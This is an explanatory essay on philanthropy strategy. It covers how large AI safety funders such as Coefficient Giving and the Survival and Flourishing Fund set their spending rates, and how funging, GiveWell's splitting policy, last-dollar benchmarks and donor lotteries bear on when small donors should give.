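# How large AI safety funders' spending rates shape when individual donors should give

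## The large funders and the small donor's choice of when to give

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on AI systems, policy work, and programmes that train people for both. Much of this happens in nonprofits and universities that depend on donations. A handful of very large funders supply most of the philanthropic money. There are also many small donors, individuals who each give too little to change the field's total noticeably.

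A small donor has to choose when to give as well as whom to support. They can fund a research group this year, or invest the money and give it later. The effect of the donation depends a good deal on how fast the large funders are spending, because their grants determine which good projects still lack money when the small donor gives.

### Who the funders are

The largest fortune behind AI safety belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through a foundation, Good Ventures. A separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, finds and recommends most of the foundation's grants. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent as Open Philanthropy in June 2017. It took its current name on 18 November 2025.

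Good Ventures owns the capital, and Coefficient Giving advises on where it should go. Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending down the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but both could live for decades, so the pace remains open. Coefficient Giving also works for donors besides Good Ventures. They provided just over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 to all causes, including malaria and farm animal welfare, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

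The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly directs the money of Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype. It runs grant rounds in which invited evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar to each applicant, and software turns their answers into grants. This method is called the S-process. The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller. It pools gifts from many donors and makes modest grants, often to individual researchers and new projects.

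The figures below for Coefficient Giving come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Those for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) come from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and its 2026 call for applications.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion (projection) | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
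| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million | $20–40 million (estimate) | All causes, mostly AI |
| Long-Term Future Fund | a few million dollars (rough guess) | a few million dollars (rough guess) | All its grants |

Only the first two figures for 2025 are the funders' own totals of what they committed or recommended. SFF's total includes about $9.7 million that Tallinn pays only if other donors give to the same organisations. Roughly $29 million of the total went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. SFF's range for 2026 includes $6–12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

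Other large givers have arrived as well. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, both looked likely to give more to AI safety in 2026 than Tallinn. It is hard to say how much more, because the numbers in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders, are often best guesses from public information, and the same dollar can be counted twice when one funder gives to another that makes its own grants.

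### Giving now or giving later

The comparison depends on *marginal cost-effectiveness*, the good done by one more dollar rather than by the average dollar. A training programme that launched fifty careers with $5 million may have no better use for the next $10,000 than replacing its laptops.

Suppose a marginal dollar does an amount of good N if given now and L if given after t years, and suppose investments return r a year. Waiting does more good when

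(1 + r)ᵗ × L > N

At a return of 7 percent, a dollar grows to about $1.40 in five years, so waiting is better if a marginal dollar five years from now does more than about 71 percent as much good as one today. That condition is fairly easy to meet if the field's opportunities stay about as good as they are, but hard to meet if they are getting worse quickly.

Donors may wait to give because their money can grow or because they hope to learn more, but waiting to learn more can prolong harm. Tuna recalled in an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that her team identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 and then acted slowly, partly because it decided to wait for more data. Lead does irreversible harm to children, and Tuna said "those are years we can't get back". This example comes from global health, where the harm of delay is much easier to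 see than in AI safety.

For AI safety, Coefficient Giving offers a more mundane reason to hurry. Organisations need time to hire, expand and make plans, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. Coefficient Giving also thinks that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, may arrive within the next few years, in which case a gift that matures later could come too late. And it expects a wave of new donors, though it is unsure how much they will give or when. New donors would take up many of the best remaining opportunities, which lowers L.

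Austin Chen, who founded the grantmaking platform Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI companies. If so, a crash in AI shares would shrink the large funders' capital, and a small donor who had saved in unrelated assets would have money just when the field was short of it. A commenter in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) was less worried, because funding may be worth much less if AI has stalled. A crash could both make money scarcer and make the problem less urgent, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

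### Fixed budgets and fixed bars

A funder's *spending rate* is the share of its available capital that it gives away in a year. A foundation with $10 billion that gives $500 million in a year has a spending rate of 5 percent. The rate can fall without anyone deciding to slow down, because assets can grow faster than giving. Coefficient Giving reported when it set out its plans for 2026 that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50 percent since the end of 2023. If Good Ventures' giving had stayed flat, its spending rate would have dropped by a third.

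A *funding gap* is the additional money a grantee could use well in a given period, so a group that needs $3 million this year and has raised $2.2 million has a gap of $800,000. Large funders rarely publish the gaps they leave, but SFF does. After its 2025 round, it simulated how its evaluators would have divided a bigger budget and published the result as *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). If they had had $15 million more to divide, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, would have received another $1.21 million.

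Whether a funder fills a gap depends on its *funding bar*, the lowest expected good per dollar it will fund. A funder with a bar of 8 units of good per dollar turns down a project expected to produce 7, even if it has unspent money.

A funder can fix either its budget or its bar, and the other then depends on the proposals it receives. Suppose that in one year a funder receives good proposals of three kinds: $40 million of work worth 10 units per dollar, $30 million worth 8, and $50 million worth 5. A funder with a fixed budget of $70 million pays for everything worth 10 or 8, so its bar is 8. A funder with a fixed bar of 8 makes the same grants.

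The next year brings better ideas, and the ten-unit proposals double to $80 million. The fixed-budget funder still spends $70 million, all of it now on ten-unit proposals, so its bar rises to 10 and $10 million of ten-unit work goes unfunded. The fixed-bar funder spends $110 million and leaves only the five-unit proposals unfunded. A small donor who gives in that second year can therefore find an unfunded project worth 10 if the large funder has a fixed budget, but nothing better than 5 if it has a fixed bar.

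A small donor who broadly shares the large funder's judgment will find the best remaining projects at or below the funder's bar. The higher the bar, the better those projects are. The best time to give therefore depends partly on whether the bar will rise or fall over the next few years, and the funder's spending rate has a large effect on that. Slow spending keeps the bar high now and leaves more capital for later, which tends to lower the bar then. A donor who disagrees with the funder about what is valuable, and is right, can find better projects at any time.

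Real funders mix the two methods. In its letter, Coefficient Giving describes a fixed bar when it says that an opportunity that clears the bar deserves funding, but it also acknowledges "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds. It tries to equalise marginal returns by shifting money to whichever fund would do more with another dollar, until no shift helps. SFF looks more like a fixed-budget funder, since it announces a sum and divides it. However, it estimated $10–20 million for its 2025 round but recommended $34.3 million.

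Neither model includes the time it takes to make a grant. Someone has to find the project, judge it and approve the money, and a funder's *grantmaking capacity* is the staff time it has for this work. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on scaling its impact. A project well above the bar can therefore go unfunded, even when the money is available, because nobody has looked at it yet. Small donors who already know such a project well have an advantage that more money from large funders does not remove by itself.

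### How a large funder's pace reaches a small donor

A large funder's spending rate most directly affects which projects remain unfunded. When the funder speeds up, it takes the better projects first, so the next dollar from anyone else does less good. How much less depends on how many good projects there are. In global health, the drop may be mild. Coefficient Giving added $3.5 billion in November 2026 for grants that GiveWell recommends. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, accepts that this lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of those grants, but expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund. Malaria programmes can absorb enormous sums, but AI safety may have less room because, by Coefficient Giving's own account, it has more promising projects than people to work on them, and money cannot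 quickly fix that.

Pace also affects whether a gift adds anything to the project it was meant for. *Funging* happens when a large funder gives less to a grantee because a small donor gave. If a donor gives a lab $10,000 and the large funder then trims its own grant by $4,000, the lab is only $6,000 better off. The fraction cancelled in this way, here 0.4, is the *offset share*. The cancelled part does not vanish, since the large funder can use the $4,000 elsewhere. With an offset share f, the good done per dollar is

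(1 − f) × g + f × h

where g is the value of a dollar to the chosen grantee and h is its value wherever the large funder puts the money it saved. If the lab's work is worth 10 and the funder's alternative is worth 8, the gift does 9.2 units of good per dollar. At an offset share of 1 it does 8, and the donor has in effect handed the money to the large funder.

The meaning of h depends on how the funder sets its spending. If the funder has a fixed budget, it spends the saved money on the next project on this year's list, and h is the value of that project. A funder with a fixed bar for grants keeps the money instead, so h is the value of a grant made years later, perhaps the least valuable one it ever expects to make (its "last dollar").

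Funging gives every donor a reason to let others give first. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which funders share the cost of grants, contrasts this with investing, where the first investors in a good company get the most equity for their money. In nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last", because whoever waits keeps more money for the things that only they care about. A large funder can counter this incentive by matching donations. SFF's matching pledges release Tallinn's money only when outside donors give, at rates set in advance, so a small gift can bring in money the grantee would not otherwise have received.

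Large funders' announcements also shape what donors expect. A small donor deciding whether to wait has to guess at next year's funding bar, and these announcements are among the best evidence available. After Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, people on the Effective Altruism Forum debated what this meant for their own giving. In the thread, *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a GiveWell employee writing in a personal capacity advised against basing decisions on "probably-wrong heuristics" about how much money GiveWell could absorb. If enough small donors leave because an announcement led them to assume that a large funder has everything covered, their leaving opens funding gaps.

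Announcements can also turn out wrong within months. In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time building new organisations that could take large grants in 2027 and 2028. A small donor could reasonably have read that as a reason to give in 2026, before the large grants began. By the end of August, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit nearly three times its 2025 total, with $352 million committed in August alone.

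## How donors wait for each other: the first coordination rules, 2013 to 2016

Good Ventures and GiveWell first encountered the incentive to give last through their work in global health. Late each year, GiveWell published a short list of recommended charities, and the same four were on it in 2014 and 2015. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) buys insecticide-treated bed nets. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) and the Deworm the World Initiative support programmes that treat children for parasitic worms, and GiveDirectly gives cash to very poor households. Good Ventures gave to these charities on GiveWell's advice, as did many individuals, who gave mostly in December.

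### Giving before or after everyone else

Good Ventures could announce its grants before individuals gave, or wait until afterward and cover any shortfall. It considered waiting, according to its *Our Giving Season Plans* (2013). GiveWell wanted Deworm the World to raise at least $2 million in the 2013 giving season. If individuals gave $1.2 million, Good Ventures could add the other $800,000 in January.

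An individual's $1,000 would then reduce Good Ventures' grant by $1,000, an offset share of 1, and Good Ventures was uncomfortable with that. It made a conservative guess at what individuals would give, announced grants covering about 75 percent of the charities' minimum targets, and promised not to top them up later. Individuals' expected giving still influenced the size of the grants, but no single gift could change a grant already announced. If individuals gave less than Good Ventures had guessed, a charity could fall short of its target.

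GiveWell and Good Ventures kept this rule in 2014, when the foundation expected to give slightly more than all individual donors combined. With that much money, topping up would have made donors' choice between charities almost meaningless. If someone gave to AMF because they preferred it to GiveDirectly, Good Ventures would have given less to AMF and more to GiveDirectly, so that both charities hit GiveWell's targets. GiveWell expected donors to respond by delaying their gifts or not reporting them.

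### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, published in December 2014, describes the problem with two imaginary donors, Alice and Bob. A charity can use, say, $1 million, and each donor is willing to give all of it. If Alice learns that Bob is going to pay, she does best by giving nothing and spending her million on something else. Bob has the same incentive, so neither wants to reveal a plan to give, and each has a reason to wait for the other. GiveWell preferred that they be honest and each pay half.

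Michelle Hutchinson pointed out in a comment on the post that this is a dilemma only if Alice and Bob disagree about where the second million should go. If they have similar values and trust each other's judgment, it doesn't matter who funds the first charity, and they can choose the next best one together. A donor who agrees with the large funder therefore loses little, even at an offset share of 1.

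GiveWell had a real case of disagreement that year. A donor had told it privately of a plan to give SCI $1 million. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor, who was especially keen on SCI, put the maximum at $8.3 million. There were two ways it could go:

- If GiveWell counted the donor's million towards its own target, it would steer $1 million less from other people to SCI. SCI would end up with $6.3 million.
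- If the donor had kept quiet until the season was over, GiveWell would have steered other people's money to SCI until it had $6.3 million. The donor's million would have come on top, for a total of $7.3 million.

GiveWell chose the midpoint, $6.8 million, which made the offset share one half. The share would have been 1 if GiveWell had made full use of the donor's information, and 0 if it had never received it. The disclosure still cost SCI $500,000, although the donor agreed that the compromise was fair.

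The midpoint may not be the right compromise. Another commenter, David Barry, suggested weighting the two totals by the money on each side, with $3.3 million for GiveWell and $1 million for the donor. That gives a total of about $6.53 million and an offset share of roughly 0.77. Barry's rule moves the compromise closer to what the larger party wants, which may be fair or may be what a small donor fears.

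Later that month GiveWell extended its compromise to anyone who disagreed with its targets. According to part II of GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, donors could write in with the size of their gift, and GiveWell would raise the charity's target by half that amount when it allocated money that others had left to its discretion. It first consulted five long-standing supporters, who weren't particularly worried about losing control over where their money went. One of them said all donations are fungible over time, because a charity that gets too much this year will probably get a smaller recommendation next year.

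### Splitting the gap

By November 2015, the four charities had a combined funding gap of about $228 million, up from about $58 million a year earlier, according to GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015). Good Ventures could have covered all of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, explained why it would not in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015).

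Karnofsky's main worry was that individual donors would leave. If Good Ventures funded the top charities completely, GiveWell would have to stop recommending them to the public and would lose tens of millions of dollars in gifts that year. It might lose much more over time, because he expected individual giving to grow a great deal. If Good Ventures instead filled whatever gaps remained after December, donors would leave more slowly, as they worked out that their gifts only saved Good Ventures money.

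He also considered having Good Ventures match individual donations dollar for dollar, as it had done with a $5 million offer for GiveDirectly in 2013 (and as Jaan Tallinn later did in AI safety). Matching gives individuals a stronger reason to donate, but it also lets them determine how much the large funder gives and to whom, so Good Ventures might give far too little to an unpopular charity.

Karnofsky chose *splitting*. The large funder commits to a fixed share of the funding gap and sticks to it regardless of what others do. He set the share at 50 percent for good but less urgent needs, and at 100 percent for needs he considered too important to leave open. The total was the larger of two numbers:

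grant = max(X, ½Y)

X was the sum of the must-fund gaps, $24.9 million, mostly to help the charities develop as organisations. Y was the sum of all the gaps that Good Ventures thought worth filling and that would also suit individual donors, about $88.8 million. Half of Y is $44.4 million, so Good Ventures granted that amount. It funded the must-fund gaps first, then worked down GiveWell's list until the money ran out.

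AMF received $22.8 million. GiveWell estimated that it needed about $27.5 million more to have a better-than-even chance that lack of money wouldn't slow its work. GiveWell expected about $15 million from all other donors by the end of January, so even if all of it had gone to AMF, a gap of $12.5 million would have remained. A small donor could be confident that a gift to AMF would buy additional nets that season, because Good Ventures had decided not to fund them all.

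Splitting also affected when it was good to give. In June 2016 AMF was short of money again, by about $11 million, and had to decide within a month or two which countries to keep negotiating with. GiveWell's *Mid-year update to top charity recommendations* (2016) advised individuals to give to AMF but recommended no grant from Good Ventures, which had already paid its share the previous November. A small donor who gave that summer could pay for distributions that might have been lost before the foundation's next round of grants.

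### An economist's view

Karnofsky discussed the policy in May 2016 with S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali had never come across splitting but thought it defensible. Under splitting, the large funder moves first and everyone can see what it has done, which is easier to handle than many people guessing each other's moves at once. Splitting also gives individuals a definite sum to aim for.

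Ali agreed that funging would drive people away, though perhaps not for a couple of years. In experiments, people often respond slowly when their incentives change, but over time their behaviour moves towards what theory predicts. A large funder could therefore fill gaps after December for several years, see no drop in donations, and wrongly conclude that nobody minded.

The notes also describe a mixture of splitting and funging. Good Ventures would fund half of each gap, wait for individuals to give, and then fill part of what was left. Suppose the gap is $10 million, Good Ventures gives $5 million, and individuals give $2 million. If the rule is to fill half the remainder, Good Ventures adds $1.5 million, and each further dollar from an individual reduces that by 50 cents. If the rule is to bring the charity up to 80 percent of its gap, Good Ventures adds $1 million, and each further dollar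 from an individual reduces that by a dollar. But if individuals had already given $3.5 million, the charity would be past 80 percent, and the next dollar would count in full. So under the 80 percent rule, a small donor can't know how much of their gift will be offset without knowing how much other individuals will give.

This was informal advice, and Ali said that he knew of no research on GiveWell's particular problem.

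### Hoffman's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Ben Hoffman, who had previously worked with GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project (as Open Philanthropy was then called), thought the policy was a mistake. He argues in *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism* that large funders shouldn't worry much about crowding out other people. Donors who find their favourite charity already funded give to something else rather than "just go home and sulk", and since their first choice was the same as the large funder's, their second choice is probably good too. On this view, Good Ventures should fund the top charities fully if they beat its other uses for the money, and otherwise give them nothing.

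Hoffman also argued in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that it was unnecessary to treat other donors as opponents in a bargaining game when they had done nothing uncooperative. Even if there was a fair share, he put Good Ventures' at more than 80 percent because it was so much richer than everyone else. Its founders had about $10 billion to give away, and the charities' entire 2015 gap was a little over 2 percent of that. He also thought partial funding misled people by suggesting both that Good Ventures considered these charities among the best uses of its money and that there wasn't enough money to go round. He doubted that both could be true.

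Karnofsky replied that he had been trying to reach the agreement he and individual donors would have made if they could have talked openly. He thought fifty percent was a plausible share over the long run because he expected individual giving to grow. He had also made the figure arbitrary on purpose, because one based on current giving would have rewarded people for giving less. He denied misleading anyone, noting that GiveWell had openly explained the gap. He also worried that full funding would be hard to reverse once other donors had left.

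Their most important disagreement was about what displaced donors would do with their money. Karnofsky accepted that full funding would have made Good Ventures' own dollars do slightly more good. But he thought other people's dollars would have done less good, and that this loss would have outweighed the gain. He gave no figures.

A simple calculation shows when he would be right. Let m be the money that small donors would give to a charity under splitting, and u the part of the gap that would stay open. A dollar is worth g at the charity, h if Good Ventures keeps it for later, and d if a displaced small donor gives it elsewhere. Compared with splitting, full funding changes the good done by

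u × (g − h) + m × (d − h)

The first term is the gain from filling a funding gap that would otherwise have stayed open. The second covers the money Good Ventures spends on what small donors would have funded anyway, which merely replaces theirs.

For AMF in 2015, take u as $12.5 million, m as $15 million and g as 10. If h is 8, full funding is better as long as d is above about 6.3, so the displaced donors must find something fairly good. If h is 1, full funding is better even if the displaced donors waste every dollar. At the time, GiveWell estimated that AMF's nets were about ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers, which Karnofsky had published as the benchmark for Good Ventures' grants. That benchmark sets h at 1, which strongly supports Hoffman's position. Karnofsky later said his best guess in 2015 had been that money saved for the end (the "last dollar") would be only somewhat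 worse than the top charities, which makes h closer to 8.

The calculation covers only one year, but Karnofsky was mostly concerned about later years. The loss can be much larger than m if full funding permanently reduces the number of people who give to effective charities, or zero if donors move on to GiveWell's next recommendation.

### What happens when gaps carry over

Karnofsky believed that splitting avoided funging. In August 2016 Carl Shulman, a researcher whose advice Karnofsky had drawn on, noticed that funging could still happen from one year to the next. According to Hoffman's account of the point, a gap that small donors leave open this year can become part of next year's gap, and Good Ventures will then pay its share. A small donor who closes part of the gap now therefore reduces Good Ventures' later grant.

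GiveWell's method for AMF in 2015 shows how this could happen. AMF was negotiating deals worth $70.4 million. GiveWell subtracted the $20.1 million it expected AMF to have available, which left a gap of $50.3 million. If an individual had given AMF $1,000 that summer and AMF had still held it in November, the gap would have been $1,000 smaller, and Good Ventures' total for the four charities would have fallen by half that amount.

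We can work out the size of the effect in a simplified case. Suppose the large funder fills a share s of the gap every year, and a fraction c of the rest carries over to the next. A small donor gives $1 just after the large funder makes its grant.

1. The unfilled gap is now $1 smaller, so next year's gap is smaller by c. The large funder gives sc less.
2. The funder would have left a share (1 − s) of that amount unfilled, and a fraction c of this would have carried over again. The following year's gap is smaller by (1 − s)c², and the funder gives s(1 − s)c² less.
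3. Each later reduction is (1 − s)c times the one before.

Adding up this geometric series gives the eventual offset share:

f = sc / (1 − (1 − s)c)

| Fraction of the unfilled gap that carries over (c) | Offset share if the funder fills half (s = 0.5) | Offset share if the funder fills 80 percent (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If everything carries over, the funder eventually cancels the whole gift, whatever its share, s. If s is one half, the funder cancels 50 cents of each dollar in the first year, a total of 75 cents by the second and 87.5 cents by the third.

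This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real charity. It assumes that the funder keeps the same share and recalculates the gap every year, that other small donors don't react, and that a dollar is equally useful whenever it arrives. It also assumes that the gift doesn't change how fast the charity grows. Early money can help a young organisation expand, which makes its later gaps bigger and may lead the large funder to give more.

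GiveWell had acknowledged in 2014 that a gift might lower Good Ventures' grant the next year, but called the link "very indirect and rough" because circumstances change so much from year to year. GiveWell was claiming that c is low, or at least that nobody can predict the offset well. AMF's history suggests otherwise. It raised a lot of money in 2011 and then struggled to spend it, and at the end of 2013 GiveWell stopped recommending it because it lacked room for more funding.

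The large funder offsets gifts to one-time opportunities least. If a charity must sign a contract this month or lose it, c is 0, and the large funder has nothing to subtract next year. A gift towards a need that will still exist next year is closer to paying early on the large funder's behalf. The large funder could avoid this problem by funding its share of only the needs that are new each year, but then some old needs might never be met.

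### The economists' theorem and some evidence

Economists had studied a similar problem for decades. A public good here is anything that benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever pays. Warr proved in 1983 that moving income between people who contribute to the same public good doesn't change the total they provide. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised the result in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986).

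Each person divides their wealth between private spending and gifts, and takes other people's gifts as given. Suppose $100 moves from Alice to Bob, when both already give more than that, and Alice then gives $100 less while Bob gives $100 more. Alice has lost $100 of wealth, but the others' gifts have risen by $100, so she can afford the same combinations of private spending and total giving as before, and her old choice is still her best one. This also holds for Bob, so total giving doesn't change.

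If Good Ventures and a small donor both supported the Against Malaria Foundation and cared only about its total funding, it wouldn't matter which of them held a particular $100. Each would give less when the other gave more, without either adopting a policy to do so.

The theorem holds only under strong conditions, which Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) set out in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. It fails if the transfer involves somebody who gives nothing, or if it makes somebody stop giving. Their review also covers Andreoni's 1988 result that only the richest person contributes once the number of potential contributors is large, which is close to the outcome Karnofsky feared. In practice, many people get a "warm glow" from giving, as Ali noted, and will give even when others would have paid. Donors also don't know each other's circumstances, and Barbieri and Malueg show that with this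 kind of private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine how large the offset share is.

GiveWell examined five cases in which AMF had considered paying for a bed net distribution and then hadn't, to see whether other funders stepped in. Most of the distributions took place later than they would have with AMF's money, on average by more than a year. GiveWell took this as some evidence that AMF's nets don't simply displace nets from other sources.

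These cases show how other funders respond when AMF stays out. They don't show how a large funder responds to an individual's gift, and there are only five of them. Still, they fit the carry-over argument fairly well. The need persisted and someone else often met it eventually, so much of the benefit of AMF's money would have been that nets arrived sooner. A year without nets means preventable deaths from malaria, so a gift can be worth making even if another funder would eventually have replaced it.

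In 2016, Good Ventures stopped using the 50 percent rule to set its total for the top charities. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, still favoured splitting for the hardest coordination problems, but recommended $50 million for the top charities on other grounds. Because this budget didn't depend on the size of the charities' funding gaps, a small donor's gift no longer directly affected the next year's total, though Good Ventures could still divide the total differently among the charities. Karnofsky also wished he had spent less of the year on coordination and more on working out how much good the money would do if Good Ventures saved it.

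## The last dollar as a benchmark for small donors, 2016 to 2021

A donor who expects funging needs to know roughly how the large funder chooses between spending and saving. Good Ventures' advisers published a rule for this in November 2015, together with the splitting policy, and rewrote half of the rule in December 2016.

### A ceiling and a benchmark

The 2015 rule capped each year's grants at 5 percent of the capital that Moskovitz and Tuna had available for giving. Each grant also had to look clearly better than giving the same amount in cash to extremely poor people.

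GiveWell gave two reasons for choosing 5 percent. First, US private foundations must pay out at least that share every year, so a funder giving less is slow compared with most large foundations. (The law hardly affected Moskovitz and Tuna, who held most of the money as personal wealth.) Second, 5 percent was about what they could expect to earn on their investments after inflation, so giving at that rate would keep their capital roughly constant. They intended to raise the percentage later, as Open Philanthropy got better at finding grants.

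Cash transfers were a convenient benchmark because they can absorb almost any amount of money. A funder that saves a dollar can always give it to a poor household ten or twenty years later, so a grant that does less good than that isn't worth making today. GiveWell assumed that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The average American's income was about 100 times what a recipient of cash transfers consumed in a year, so a grant that helped Americans had to produce more than $100 of benefit per dollar. The test was looser for early grants in an unfamiliar field, since they were made partly to learn.

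The ceiling of about $500 million, 5% of roughly $10 billion, made no difference in either year. According to Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy finished investigating less than $20 million of grants in 2015 and expected a little over $100 million in 2016, not counting gifts to GiveWell's top charities. It was short of staff time rather than money. A funder that far below its ceiling behaves much like one with a fixed bar, so if a small donor had paid for one of those grants, Good Ventures would probably just have saved the money.

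### From cash transfers to the last dollar

Saved money could do at least as much good as cash transfers, but the funder might find a much better use for it. In December 2016 Karnofsky tried to estimate how much better. A dollar saved now adds to what the funder will give away last, as it uses up its capital. A grant is worth making today only if it does more good than this last dollar.

GiveWell estimated that its top charities, apart from GiveDirectly, did 3 to 7 times as much good per dollar as cash. If the last dollar was only as good as cash, Good Ventures should have given those charities as much as it could. But Karnofsky could imagine several ways in which it might later find billions of dollars' worth of better opportunities:

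- It might conclude that the welfare of future generations matters far more than it had assumed.
- It might reach a similar conclusion about animals.
- A field such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness might become able to use billions of dollars well.
- Something nobody had thought of might turn up.

He gave each a 10 percent chance of making the last dollar 5 times as good as the top charities, and treated them as independent. The chance that at least one happens is then

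1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

If a dollar given to the top charities does 1 unit of good, a 34 percent chance of doing 5 units is worth about 1.7. Saving is better even if the money does no good in the other 66 percent of cases.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the 10 percent figure, since a chance of 5.5 percent for each possibility would be enough. It depends more on the possibilities being independent. If all four always occurred together, the chance that any of them happened would be only 10 percent, worth 0.5 units, and saving would be better only if the last dollar did at least 0.56 units of good the rest of the time. They probably overlap somewhat, because anyone who comes to care much more about future generations will also find AI risk more urgent. For saving to be better, the money would also have to do 5 times as much good after the funder had used up its best opportunities.

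Karnofsky offered the calculation as a very rough way of thinking and said he had "very low confidence" in his view of the last dollar. His benchmark had risen from at most a third of the value of the top charities to more than their value, mostly through reflection and discussion. The new benchmark was much less useful for deciding on a particular grant because so much depended on questions nobody could settle.

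Taken literally, it meant that Good Ventures should give the top charities as little as possible, which Hoffman's argument against partial funding also implied. Karnofsky recommended $50 million anyway. Following his best guess each year could have moved more than $100 million in or out of the charities' budgets, and neither they nor other donors could plan around that. He also felt he would fall short morally by giving almost nothing to proven ways of helping poor people in order to save for more speculative work.

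If Karnofsky's guess was right, Good Ventures' last dollar would do more good than a dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation. A small donor's gift to the foundation would then do more good if Good Ventures gave the foundation that much less, and saved the money for its last dollar, than if the gift bought extra nets. Oddly, donors who shared Karnofsky's values therefore had reason to hope for funging.

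A year later Open Philanthropy gave up on a single benchmark. It planned to divide its capital into buckets, each based on a different view of what matters and with its own standard for saving. It expected at least half the capital to go to "long-termist" buckets, where it would judge grants by how much they improve civilisation's long-run prospects. These buckets would fund most work on AI risk, so the relevant benchmark for AI safety donors became the last dollar spent from them. Open Philanthropy thought its giving might not peak for ten years or more.

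### Putting a price on the last long-termist dollar

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described the simplest form of the rule in a January 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Each year the funder should pay for everything better than its last dollar and save the rest of its money. To plan its spending, it needs to estimate how good the last dollar is and how many opportunities will be better than that in each future year.

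Cotra looked for a long-termist equivalent of cash transfers, something that could absorb billions of dollars without becoming much less effective. She settled on research to speed up the response to new diseases, such as work on vaccines against whole families of viruses. If funding made this faster response possible in 2040 instead of 2041, it would remove part of one year's risk that a pandemic destroys civilisation.

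Cotra estimated that the last dollar would reduce existential risk at a cost of $200 trillion per world saved. At that rate, $1 billion would lower the risk by about 1 in 200,000, and lowering it by one percentage point would cost $2 trillion. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* calculated that a government using ordinary cost-benefit analysis should be willing to pay up to $16.5 trillion for the same one-point reduction, which is about eight times Cotra's figure.

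Cotra meant the estimate to be conservative, and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after the interview, Cotra (2021) said she was now trying to work out how much risk the last long-termist dollar could remove. For AI, she expected the best opportunities to come in the five or ten years before transformative AI, because earlier than that people know too little about what will help and there are fewer people to fund. Afterwards, there may be so much money that one more donor hardly matters.

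She also said that Open Philanthropy was finding far fewer long-termist grants than it wanted, and that it hoped to fund basically everything above the last dollar. In AI safety, then, it acted like a funder with a fixed bar and too few proposals.

### Shulman's lotteries

Carl Shulman thought small donors could use the large funder's last dollar as a floor and then try to beat it. He had started from the problem that a donor with $1,000 can't sensibly spend a hundred hours on research before giving it away, or start a new organisation with it. Shulman (2014), in *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors*, suggested exchanging the gift for a 1-in-n chance of giving n times as much. Casinos and financial markets offer such chances, at a cost.

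Two donors can avoid most of that work by betting with each other. In an example from *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016), one donor is about to give $500,000 to a charity that can use almost any amount. Another has $1,000 but wants to support something that needs at least $100,000. The small donor gives the $1,000 to the large donor's charity. In return, the large donor gives $100,000 to the small donor's choice with a probability of 1 in 100. The bet doesn't change the average amount going to either donor's cause, and the small donor only has to do serious research after winning. If that research takes a hundred hours, the small donor spends an average of one hour on it per bet.

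Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, hosted the first lottery of this kind that winter. Entrants gave to his donor-advised fund, a charity account whose holder recommends where the money goes, and a public US government random-number service picked the winner. Nothing legally bound Christiano or the charity holding the account to follow the winner's wishes, so entrants relied on his reputation. Eighteen people put in a total of $45,650. The winner, drawn in January 2017, had contributed $5,050, which gave them an 11 percent chance. Others have run many lotteries since, according to *Donor lotteries*, and by 2023 the organiser was Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income.

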